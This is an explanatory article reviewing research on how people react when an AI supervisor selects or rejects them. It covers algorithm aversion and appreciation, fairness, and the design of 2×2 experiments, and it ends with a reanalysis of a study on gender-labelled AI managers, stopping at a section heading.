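# How people react when an AI supervisor evaluates, selects or rejects them

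## Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and being judged by an algorithm

Employers use software to screen job applications, assign shifts, score performance and recommend people for promotion or dismissal. An *AI supervisor* is any system that evaluates people, assigns them work or selects among them, whether the system is real or only described. A *decision subject* is a person it makes a decision about. Researchers in psychology, economics and management ask whether decision subjects think a verdict is fair and whether they would have taken it better from a human.

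Much of this research borrows two terms from older work on forecasting. *Algorithm aversion* means judging or using an algorithm less favourably than a human who does the same thing equally well or worse. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving an algorithm's judgement more weight or favour than the same judgement from a human. In the experiments that introduced the terms, participants used an algorithm, or declined to use one, to predict something about other people. No algorithm judged the participants themselves, so we need to state exactly what those experiments measured before applying their results to rejected job applicants.

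### Aversion: watching a model make mistakes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas outperformed human experts, but the experts did not believe it. For decades afterwards, the evidence that people distrust algorithms was mostly anecdotes like this one. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed and tested a specific cause, which is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

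In their first study, 361 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School played the part of an MBA admissions officer. Their task was to predict how well real past students had done, as a percentile of the class, from application data such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model built on the same data made predictions too. Before the main decision, the researchers varied what people saw:

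- 91 participants saw no forecasts at all.
- 90 made 15 forecasts of their own and learned each student's true percentile.
- 90 saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true percentiles.
- 90 saw both their own forecasts and the model's, with the true percentiles.

All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

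The model was more accurate than the participants. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, its average error was 23.1 percentiles and theirs was 26.7. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people with no experience of either forecaster and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

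Inflated expectations may be part of the reason. In a later study in the same paper, 1,036 online participants ranked US states by airline traffic. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Expectations are not the whole explanation, because even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

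Many people kept using the model even after seeing it make errors, and those who had not seen errors showed little aversion to it. Participants who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Other researchers nevertheless cited the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) set out to correct this misreading in *Algorithm appreciation*.

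### Appreciation: one number, two labels

Logg and her co-authors asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the estimate. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half the participants read that this number was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. A design that keeps the content identical and changes only the stated source is called a *label manipulation*.

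The outcome measure was weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, participants gave it an average weight of 0.45. For example, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then read advice of 163 would move 9 of the 20 pounds and settle on 152. When the advice was labelled as human, the average weight was 0.30, which would take the same person to 149. People generally move too little towards advice, and here the advice was almost exactly right, so the algorithm label helped participants by moving them closer to the correct answer.

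The effect appeared again when people forecast the chart positions of songs and guessed how attractive one person would find another. Researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite. The effect weakened, though, when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

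### Why the findings differ

Both findings can be right because the experiments differed. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed participants a record of the algorithm's mistakes and offered their own judgement as the alternative, while Logg and her colleagues showed no record and compared the algorithm with strangers. Attachment to one's own opinion does not fully explain the aversion, because Dietvorst's team also found it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. However, people bet on the model more readily when the alternative was someone else's forecasts than when it was their own.

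Researchers also disagree because they define algorithm aversion differently. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that researchers apply the term to cases where the algorithm performs better than people, where nobody knows which performs better, and even where people perform better. Preferring the human is a clear mistake only if the algorithm is better and accuracy is all that matters. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* also reports that some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably superior, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm.

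People's reactions also depend on which human the algorithm is compared with. Sunstein and Gaffe conclude that aversion is more likely when the human is an expert, and appreciation when the human is a randomly chosen person. For Logg's participants, the human alternative was the guesses of earlier volunteers. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues compared algorithms with human experts on a wide range of tasks, and people trusted the algorithm less in 77% of them.

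Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund proposed a simpler explanation in a 2024 working paper, arguing that much of the aversion comes from asking people about hypothetical situations. According to Sunstein and Gaffe's summary, people use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgements. If the same holds for people who are being judged, studies that ask them to imagine a rejection may overstate how much they mind being judged by an algorithm.

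Qin and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt to reconcile the evidence in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people's preference depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether they think the task calls for treating someone as an individual. Coders rated each study's setting on both questions. Where the AI seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, people favoured the AI by 0.27 standard deviations on average. In all other settings they favoured the human, by 0.50. MIT Sloan, one co-author's business school, gives the example of predicting a product's sales, for which people prefer the AI. For medical diagnosis, patients prefer a doctor even where the AI is more accurate, because they want their particular circumstances considered.

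Hiring and promotion look more like diagnosis than like sales forecasting, so the theory predicts aversion in most cases where an AI selects people. This prediction is an extrapolation, and it relies on coders' ratings as a proxy for what participants thought. Appreciation was stronger when each participant encountered only an AI or only a human, as job applicants usually do. It was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which seems to conflict with Logg and Schlund's finding. The two comparisons differ, because a person can state an attitude after a real decision or make a choice in an imaginary one. Even so, the results leave it unclear whether questionnaires make people look more averse than they are.

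Other reviews also find that the setting matters. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, separates AI used as a tool from AI that acts as an agent and makes decisions with some autonomy. An AI supervisor is closer to an agent. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that aversion weakens or even reverses in highly embarrassing situations, where customers may be glad that a machine does not judge them. That advantage may not carry over to an AI supervisor, because its purpose is to judge people.

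### Advising, deciding for someone and judging them

Antoniou (2025) opens *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* by describing negative attitudes to taking advice from algorithms, delegating tasks to them and accepting outcomes they produce. Researchers often call all three algorithm aversion, although the person's role differs in each.

People who take advice keep the final word, as Logg's participants did with the 163-pound estimate. Dietvorst's participants delegated when they staked their bonus on the model. Delegating means choosing to give up the decision, and the person who does so benefits when the algorithm is right. People who delegate often compare the options on their merits. *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (AIhub, 2023) reports a study of more than 1,000 people, who were much more likely to pick an algorithm for dating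 or share-buying decisions once they heard that it had the better chance of success. They were also more willing to accept an algorithm if they could review its share picks before it invested the money.

People being evaluated usually can't choose between a human and an algorithm, because the employer has already chosen. The MBA students in Dietvorst's first study were in this position. Participants and a model estimated the students' success, and nobody asked the students which forecaster they preferred. People being evaluated also may not want accuracy. It helps everyone who takes advice or delegates, but it helps a candidate only if an accurate judge would pick that candidate. A student whose success the model overestimated would have gained from the error.

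Research on people judged by algorithms still uses terms defined for people who take advice from them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors (2025)* studies dishonesty when an algorithm audits people, yet it defines aversion as resistance to relying on algorithms and appreciation as readiness to follow their advice. Dietvorst and his co-authors also treated the two roles alike when they wrote that people would forgive an admissions committee for an error more readily than an admissions algorithm. Participants in their experiments acted as admissions officers, never as applicants.

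Antoniou models two possible sources of aversion. In the model, an evaluator approves work if its expected quality, given what they can see and who produced it, at least equals their distaste for that kind of producer. Someone may therefore mark down an algorithm because they think it less able or because they dislike dealing with it. In a preregistered experiment, participants were told that answers to economic questions came from human economists or from AI chatbots, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favour the humans. Participants were again assessing an algorithm's work, so the result does not show how they would feel if an algorithm assessed theirs. The distinction still applies to AI supervisors. An employee may object that a machine judges badly or that a machine is judging at all, and only the first objection should fade as the machine improves.

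### Verdicts and errors

*Error feedback* shows how accurate a judge has been. Dietvorst's participants received it for up to 15 forecasts, each shown with the true answer. *Outcome feedback* is the decision a person receives about themselves, such as selected or not selected. Rejected applicants get outcome feedback but usually never learn whether the decision was right, because nobody, including the employer, observes how they would have done in the job.

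People can still draw conclusions about the judge from a verdict, using what they believe about themselves. Suppose an applicant thinks there is an 80% chance that she deserves the job, and that the judge gets 80% of cases right, whether or not the candidate is deserving. By Bayes' rule, a rejection should leave her thinking there is a 50% chance that the judge got it wrong:

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

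If she had been selected, the same beliefs would put the chance of a mistake at about 6%. So a gap between how winners and losers rate a judge does not by itself prove that anyone is reasoning in a self-serving way. If she instead faced a human she believed to be 90% accurate, she would put the chance that a rejection was wrong at only about 31%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a rejected applicant could think worse of an algorithm than of a human without having seen either make a mistake. Real applicants may reason quite differently.

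Experiments on delegation suggest that people sometimes treat a bad outcome as evidence of a bad decision. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises work with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer in which participants could let an algorithm choose lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate to one that maximised the expected payout, but fewer trusted one that tried to infer what they would choose. Participants became more likely to abandon the algorithm after a payoff of zero, even though a zero is weak evidence of a bad choice, since good gambles also lose. This happened only with the algorithm that tried to copy their preferences.

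### Fairness and the fair process effect

*Outcome favourability* is how good a verdict is for the person who receives it. An employee whom a software system passes over for a team leader's job, for example, receives an unfavourable outcome. Favourability differs from fairness, because someone can win a promotion and still think a colleague deserved it. Organisational psychologists usually distinguish four kinds of fairness, which Jason Colquitt measured separately in an influential 2001 study.

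- *Procedural fairness* concerns how the system reached the decision: whether it applied the same criteria to everyone, used accurate information and left room to correct mistakes.
- *Distributive fairness* concerns who got what, and so whether the job went to the person who had earned it.
- *Interpersonal fairness* concerns whether the employee met with courtesy and respect.
- *Informational fairness* concerns whether anyone gave an honest and adequate explanation.

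A fair procedure can make a bad outcome easier to accept. Psychologists call this the *fair process effect*, a term that dates to work by Robert Folger and colleagues in 1979. In its best-known form, the gap in satisfaction between people who get good news and people who get bad news is narrower when the procedure seems fair. But losing a fair contest can also hurt the loser's self-esteem, because it takes away an excuse.

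Whether a rejection is easier or harder to take from an AI supervisor depends partly on whether people regard its procedure as fair, and their intuitions about that are mixed. In one study by Dietvorst's team, participants compared the model with another participant on a scale from 1 (model much better) to 5 (person much better). On average, they rated the model better at weighing information consistently (2.05), but the person better at finding underappreciated candidates (4.04) and treating each student individually (3.48). A rejected candidate might therefore take the news better from software if she cares most about equal treatment, and worse if she thinks of herself as an unusual case. Ratings collected after a verdict also reflect both the procedure and the result, so experiments often vary the decision-maker and the verdict independently.

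### How widely employers use these systems

Estimates of how many people face such systems vary widely, mainly because surveys count different things. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), 90% of US firms had at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for the European countries surveyed was 79%, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management* (2025). These tools do not necessarily use AI. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one 2024 survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers and another in which 14.5% of firms used it. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized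 and mid-cap EU companies, in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026), a secondary source, more than 90% of employers use automation, which may not involve AI, to filter job applicants. In *Algorithmic management*, a survey by the union federation UNI Europa mostly of people in European technology and telecommunications, 34% did not know whether their workplace was introducing algorithmic management tools.

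## How experiments separate the decision-maker from the verdict

A survey can't easily show whether employees mind having an AI supervisor. Suppose a company surveys the people its software promoted and the people it passed over, then puts the same questions to employees of a firm where managers decide. The promoted employees were probably more capable or more confident before anyone judged them, so the promotion may have little to do with their happier answers. Firms that use such software also differ in other ways from firms that don't, and those differences may affect how their employees answer.

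*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) explains why studies of workplaces that already have AI managers can overstate how popular those managers are. Employers introduce AI managers first in sectors where they suit the work, and the workers there have chosen to join or to stay. Workers with insecure jobs may praise the system because they suspect their employer will see their answers. Researchers also rarely have a similar group of workers under human managers for comparison.

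Experimenters avoid these problems by choosing at random who faces an AI and who gets good news. The groups should then be alike on average in ability, confidence and everything else, so any later difference in their answers comes from the treatment or from luck.

### Four groups and three effects

The basic experiment has four groups. Researchers assign each participant at random to a human or an AI decision-maker and, independently, to selection or rejection. This is a *2×2 design*. Afterwards everyone rates the decision-maker, for example on fairness. Three quantities summarise the four average ratings:

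- The *outcome effect* is the average of (human selected − human rejected) and (AI selected − AI rejected).
- The *decision-maker effect* is the average of (AI selected − human selected) and (AI rejected − human rejected).
- The *interaction* is (AI selected − AI rejected) − (human selected − human rejected).

Here is an invented example, with ratings out of 10:

| | Selected | Rejected | Selected − rejected |
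|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| AI | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| AI − human | −1 | 0 | −1 (interaction) |

Being selected rather than rejected raises ratings by 3 points when a human decides and by 2 when an AI does, so the outcome effect is 2.5 on average. Selected people rate the AI 1 point lower than the human, and rejected people rate both the same, so the decision-maker effect is −0.5 on average. The interaction is −1 because the verdict changes ratings by 1 point less when an AI decides.

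In this example, the whole difference is among the selected people, who give the AI less credit for good news. A researcher who studied only rejected people would compare 5 with 5 and correctly find no gap in that group.

The interaction alone does not show which group the difference comes from. If selected people rated the AI 8 and rejected people rated it 6, the interaction would still be −1, but it would now arise because rejected people reacted less badly to the AI, and the decision-maker effect would be +0.5. Readers need all four averages. They also need the share of people selected, because the formula for the decision-maker effect weights both groups equally, while most real selection rejects far more people than it accepts. With one person in ten selected, the average gap in the original example would be only −0.1.

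Regression tables can be misread for a related reason. *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023) is a *preregistration*, a research plan filed before data collection, for a three-wave experiment with online workers. The workers were told that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them to a better or worse job. The regression uses the human employer and the worse job as reference categories, so the coefficient on the AI measures the difference between the AI and the human only among people who got bad news. With the invented ratings, that difference is 5 − 5 = 0. A reader who took it for the overall effect of the decision-maker would report 0 instead of −0.5.

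### Why interactions need large samples

The outcome effect and the decision-maker effect are both *main effects*, meaning that each is an average over the other factor. An interaction is harder to measure. The statistician Andrew Gelman shows why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people are split equally among the four groups, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of σ. A main effect compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is

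√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as a main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. Detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many.

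In the invented example, suppose σ is 2 points and 400 people take part. Main effects then have a standard error of 0.2, and the interaction has one of 0.4. The outcome effect is 12.5 standard errors from zero, so it is almost certain to be detected. The decision-maker effect and the interaction are each 2.5 standard errors from zero, because the interaction and its standard error are both twice as large. A conventional significance test would detect each of them about 71% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 500 people. If the interaction were −0.5, the same size as the decision-maker effect, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,000 people.

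Small studies also overestimate the interactions they find. Gelman gives the example of a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the study has only a 10% chance of detecting it, and estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true value.

Few psychology experiments have enough participants to detect a typical interaction reliably. Sommet and colleagues, in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, examined 159 studies from influential journals and put the median chance of detecting one at 18%. In their simulations, power rose by 75% with a mixed design, in which each person goes through more than one condition. This design has a drawback for research on AI supervisors, because someone who meets both a human and an AI judge can guess what the study is about. Qin and colleagues'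 meta-analysis also found that people favoured AI more when they encountered only one of the two.

Researchers sometimes claim an interaction without testing for one. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, describes a common version of this mistake, in which a team finds a significant effect in one group but not the other and concludes that the effects differ. Suppose selected people rate the AI significantly lower than the human, while the gap among rejected people is not significant. The two gaps could still be nearly the same size, so the team has to test the difference between them.

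The preregistration of the worker experiment calls for 40 people in each of eight groups but gives the total as 640 instead of 320. It also allows for losing 40% of participants at each of two later waves, which would reduce the planned 1,300 recruits to 468. The plan does not specify the units of its target effect of 0.2. If they are standard deviations, even 640 people would give only about a 24% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. The researchers ultimately invited 2,375 workers, of whom 1,502 finished.

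### Five versions of the design

In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025), teams of three solved a puzzle and were then told that a human or AI manager had chosen the best player. In *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026), lecturers told students that either the lecturer or an AI had allocated their course topics. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people were paid to craft a tool in the video game Minecraft under either human managers or functioning AI managers. The table also includes the worker experiment and one that Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

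| Experiment | Human or AI | Source of the verdict | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Yasseri | Label only, assigned by team | Random draw for a £0.50 award | 556 US adults |
| *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* | Label only | Random assignment to a better or worse job | Online workers, 640 planned |
| Esch and colleagues | Label only, assigned by course | One matching algorithm for everyone; students rated how well they did | 329 students |
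| Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan | Real software or a real researcher | Real check, reversed at random for half; $1.30 bonus | 504 online workers, 363 on day two |
| Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues | Working AI or real players | The manager's own rating, which set pay | 382 Minecraft players |

### Random verdicts and deception

Researchers who randomise a verdict usually have to lie to participants about it. Cui and Yasseri drew the winner at random and revealed only at the end that no manager existed. If a real manager had picked the best player, the winners would probably have been better players than the losers. The random draw makes the two groups comparable, but it also means that the strongest player in a team is as likely to lose as the weakest, and teammates who have just worked together may notice. If people accept a rejection more readily when they think it is right, random verdicts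 will make rejection look more provoking than it is in a well-run workplace.

Deception also affects later experiments. Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science, argues that people who learn they were deceived in one experiment will trust the next one less, which is a serious problem when the same volunteers take part in many studies. Experimental economists generally avoid deception for this reason, but psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have no such norm. Recruitment rules can also narrow the sample. Cui and Yasseri found their participants through the company Prolific. According to its help page *What are deception studies*, researchers may invite only people who have said they are comfortable with such studies, so people recruited this way know that a manager may not be real.

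Suspicion distorts the results most when it differs between the groups. Cui and Yasseri made participants wait 20 seconds for a verdict on their teamwork. Participants may readily believe that software judged them that quickly, but find it harder to believe that a person did. Esch and colleagues had lecturers in the human condition pause for two or three minutes, as if they were allocating topics. This made the story more believable, but students in the AI condition got their topics sooner, so the conditions differed in speed as well as in the stated decision-maker.

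Researchers could avoid lying to participants by having a human and an algorithm both judge everyone, then choosing at random whose verdict counts. The random choice would keep the overall comparison between human and AI sound. But comparing selected with rejected people would mix the effect of being selected with the effects of whatever led to selection. If the algorithm and the human favoured different candidates, the people selected by one would also differ from those selected by the other.

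Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan compromised by using real judges but randomizing whether participants heard the true verdict. Participants took a 100-item personality test and earned a bonus if their judge decided that they had taken it seriously. Software checked some of the tests and a researcher checked the others, using identical criteria, such as whether someone had given nearly the same answer to everything. The next day, half of those who returned were told the true result and half were told the opposite. Some conscientious workers were therefore told that they had been careless and would lose the bonus, while some careless ones were promised it. This made the verdict random among people who had worked equally seriously. The researchers then revealed the truth and paid everyone who had earned the bonus or had wrongly been promised it. However, half the verdicts were false, although the same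 paper presents experiments in online marketplaces as a way to avoid deception.

### Imagined judges and paid work

In a *vignette study*, participants read about a situation and say how they would feel in it. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that this method makes people look more hostile to AI managers than they would be in practice. People overestimate how strongly and how long a future event will upset them. Those who have never had an AI manager may rely on news coverage, much of it about harsh conditions in warehouses. Participants may also report how they feel now about giving up a human manager, because that is easier than predicting how they would feel after months under an AI one.

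The paper supports this argument with a survey and a paid experiment. In the survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share that disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. This hostility did not appear in the experiment, where workers took the personality test seriously at nearly the same rate under software (63.9%) as under a researcher (64.3%), and their motivation and fairness ratings did not differ significantly.

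This is weaker evidence against vignettes than it looks, because survey respondents were considering AI managers in general, while the online workers in the experiment faced a single check on whether they had filled in a questionnaire carefully. A worker could object to software deciding promotions and still not mind it deciding a $1.30 bonus.

The experiment could also have missed a fairly large interaction. About 220 of the workers who returned had taken the test seriously. By Gelman's formula, a group that size gives an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The interaction was not significant, and the researchers also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no interaction" by at least 16 to 1. But a Bayes factor depends on the effect size assumed under the rival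 hypothesis, and it can favour "no interaction" even when a small one exists.

Vignettes are still useful because they let researchers randomise a verdict without deceiving anyone, and study dismissals or other serious losses that no ethics committee would allow them to inflict. Esch and colleagues suggest using them for very bad outcomes, which were hard to create in an experiment where the worst result was an unwanted seminar topic. Researchers could test Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan's criticism directly by describing an experiment to one randomly chosen group, putting another through it, and asking both the same questions.

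### Labels and working systems

A label manipulation, which changes only the stated decision-maker, is the cleanest test of whether people care who judges them. In Esch and colleagues' experiment, the same matching algorithm allocated topics in every course, so reactions to the AI could not have come from a difference in how it allocated them. Using the same algorithm throughout also meant that no AI took part, even in the AI condition.

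Telling people that an AI is involved can affect them even when none is. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had participants solve word puzzles, sometimes believing that an adaptive AI was supporting them. No AI helped anyone, but the researchers still found a placebo effect. Label experiments measure how people react to their idea of AI, which changes as they gain experience with the technology. Esch and colleagues collected their data over four semesters from the summer of 2023, so their later students may have understood "an AI" differently from the earlier ones.

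Experiments with working systems again face the problem that the 2×2 design was meant to solve. In the Minecraft experiment, human managers gave the top rating to 46% of attempts, whereas the AI that applied fixed rules gave it to 1%. Pay depended on the ratings, so workers under that AI earned 40% less. Simply comparing workers under humans and under the AI would therefore mix the effect of the judge with the effect of worse verdicts. To address this, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues compared each rating with the worker's own estimate of their skill. They also gave some human managers the AI's recommendations, which brought the human ratings closer to the AI's. But the AI gave almost nobody the top rating, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how people react when it does.

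The experiment does include much that label studies leave out. Workers did a job they knew, had some freedom in how to do it, and went through three rounds of monitoring, evaluation and pay. The better design depends on the question. An employer deciding whether to install a particular system may want to know the combined effect of a new decision-maker and different verdicts, since its staff would experience both. A researcher asking whether people object to AI as such needs to keep the verdicts equal.

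### What to measure, and when

Collecting ratings before the verdict makes an experiment more precise, because researchers can adjust for people who rate everybody highly. If the correlation between ratings before and after is 0.6, this adjustment cuts the sample needed by about 36%. But the earlier questions can reveal the experiment's purpose. To disguise it in the worker experiment, researchers hid the questions about algorithms among unrelated ones and ran the final survey under another employer's name.

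The two ratings should also be of the same thing. Cui and Yasseri first asked about human and AI managers in general, then about the particular manager who had made the award. A lower second rating may reflect disappointment with the verdict, but it may also reflect the difference between rating managers in general and rating one who has just made a decision.

Not every experiment randomises the outcome. Esch and colleagues asked students how favourable the allocation had been for them, then compared the answers with ratings of fairness, trust and emotion from the same survey. If favourability and these ratings are correlated, the result may have shaped the student's view of the process. But a student who disliked the process might also rate the result lower, and a cheerful student might rate everything highly. Esch and colleagues caution that their measure is a personal judgement made after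 the allocation. The allocated topic's rank in the student's own list of preferences would have been a firmer measure, although still not a randomised one.

People's choice of decision-maker can conflict with how they rate the decisions. *Ruled by robots* (2024) describes an online experiment on redistributing money in which more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, yet they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Choices depend on what people expect and ratings on what they got, so neither measure can replace the other. Choices are most informative when they have consequences, for example when job candidates choose who evaluates them and are paid only if selected. Even then, the choice doesn't show whether a candidate thinks the algorithm is fairer or just expects a better result from it.

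### Dropouts, shared groups and missed labels

Random assignment protects a comparison only if people stay in the experiment. Suppose half the people an AI rejects would rate it 3 and half would rate it 7, for an average of 5. If half of the angrier group leaves before answering, the average rises to about 5.7, and the AI looks better than it should. In Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan's experiment, 28% of workers did not return on the second day, but a similar share left under software and under a researcher. The verdict could not have driven them away, because workers learned it only when they came back.

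Groups complicate the statistics. Cui and Yasseri assigned managers to whole teams and Esch and colleagues assigned decision-makers to whole courses. People in the same group share conversations or a lecturer, so their answers tend to be alike, and each extra member adds less information than an unrelated person would. The sample is worth its actual size divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the group size and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between groups. Esch and colleagues' 329 students came from 39 courses, an average of 8.4 each. If ρ were 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, they would be worth about 190 unrelated students when comparing human and AI. The researchers allowed for this by giving each course its own baseline in their model. The regression equation that Cui and Yasseri publish has no term for the team, so it may overstate how precisely they measured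 differences between managers. They also analysed men and women separately across six types of manager, which leaves only about 15 winners in each combination.

Finally, some participants never notice who judged them. A *manipulation check* asks them, usually near the end. Dropping everyone who answers wrongly can bias the comparison, because attentive people may differ from inattentive ones, and a rejected worker may remember the algorithm because it annoyed her. An *intention-to-treat* analysis instead keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group. This analysis is the main target in the worker experiment's preregistration.

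Intention-to-treat results understate the effect on people who noticed the label. Suppose 75% of the AI group believe that an AI judged them, and so do 10% of the human group, by mistake. The label has changed the beliefs of 65% of people. If the intention-to-treat effect is −0.5, the estimated effect on people whose beliefs changed is −0.5 ÷ 0.65, or about −0.77. This calculation assumes that the label affects ratings only through what people believe about their judge. The intention-to-treat figure of −0.5 is more useful to an employer who wants to predict the effect of announcing an AI supervisor to a distracted workforce.

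## Being selected or passed over by an AI manager

Cui and Yasseri's team experiment resembles a very small promotion contest, in which one player in three wins an award. They released their first results in February 2025 and published a revised paper in March 2026. The published coefficients support a less specific conclusion than the experiment's best-known finding, which is that people react worst when an AI manager with a female label passes them over. A larger follow-up involving the same two researchers found no effect of written gender labels.

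### One puzzle, six managers and a random award

The participants were US adults with an average age of 37.5. Before the game, they rated an experienced human manager and a trained AI manager from 0 to 10 on how trustworthy, competent and fair each would be when deciding team awards. They also rated how willing they would be to work under each, then answered the same questions about male and female managers.

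Each person then had two minutes alone to solve a puzzle by finding a robber with blue trousers, a striped hat and a moustache among similar cartoon characters. In the second round, they worked on the puzzle in teams of three. Teammates could see one another's earlier answers and used a chat box to agree on a joint one. They knew that the best player would win £0.50 and that a manager would choose the winner on grounds such as problem-solving and communication. They saw the manager described on screen as human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender.

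Participants read that the researchers had trained the algorithm only on data from groups of one gender and had then assigned it that gender. A "female AI" was therefore an algorithm that had supposedly learned only from women, which is different from a machine with a woman's name or voice.

After the second round, players rated their own contribution and each teammate's from 0 to 10. They waited for the decision with the manager's label on the screen, then learned who had won. The winner was actually drawn at random. Players then rated that manager's trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and said how willing they would be to work with a similar one again.

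### How the award changed fairness ratings

Before the game, average ratings were around 7, with human managers slightly ahead of AI ones. People who thought male managers were fair tended to think the same of female managers (a correlation of 0.65), but people's views of human managers barely predicted their views of AI managers (0.10).

Ratings generally rose among players who won and fell among those who lost. They fell most, among both men and women, when a female-labelled AI had passed the player over. Trinity College Dublin (2026) highlighted this result when it announced the paper, noting that participants reacted more negatively to the female AI although the decision was identical.

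In their supplementary tables, Cui and Yasseri report separate regression models for 246 women and 245 men, adjusted for earlier ratings, age and education. Each figure below is the difference in fairness, in points, compared with people who won under a male human manager. It applies to participants who thought they had contributed exactly as much as their teammates.

| Manager | Women who won | Women who lost | Men who won | Men who lost |
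|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male human | 0 (reference) | −1.64 | 0 (reference) | −1.46 |
| Female human | −1.65 | −2.21 | −0.10 | −2.57 |
| Human, gender unspecified | −0.23 | −2.34 | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| Male AI | 0.60 | −1.33 | −0.64 | −1.36 |
| Female AI | −1.13 | −3.47 | −0.16 | −2.87 |
| AI, gender unspecified | −0.41 | −3.60 | −1.07 | −2.00 |

The coefficient of −3.47 for women who lost under a female AI manager is large and statistically significant, but it compares them with women who won under a male human manager. The two groups differ in the outcome, the type of manager and the manager's gender, so we cannot tell from the coefficient which difference mattered. The same problem affects every coefficient in the table. The reference group is also small, perhaps 14 women, and if those women happened to be unusually pleased, every other group would look worse by comparison.

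Cui and Yasseri report no direct comparison of AI and human managers who gave the same verdict. Among men who lost, the change in ratings differed significantly across managers, but that test does not identify which managers differed. Subtracting one coefficient from another gives a rough comparison. By this estimate, women who lost rated the female AI 1.26 points below the female human, and men who lost rated it 0.30 points below. With about 27 losing players of each sex per manager type, each difference has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so chance could account for both.

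The gap between the female AI and the male AI is larger, at 2.14 points among women who lost and 1.51 among men who lost, both more than twice their standard errors. Among men, the gap appeared mainly after a loss. Women who won also rated the female AI 1.73 points below the male AI, so their lower opinion of it did not depend on losing. Women who lost rated the female AI and the AI of unspecified gender equally low, and only the male AI higher. The women's results therefore do not fit the idea of a special penalty for a female AI that denies an award.

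Cui and Yasseri explain the pattern with *role congruity theory*, which holds that people judge female leaders harshly because stereotypes of women as warm and communal conflict with stereotypes of leaders as assertive. They suggest that people apply both this prejudice and their scepticism about AI to a female AI. If so, people should respond better to an AI without a gender than to a female one. Men who lost did, but women who lost did not.

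### Whether AI managers fared worse than human ones

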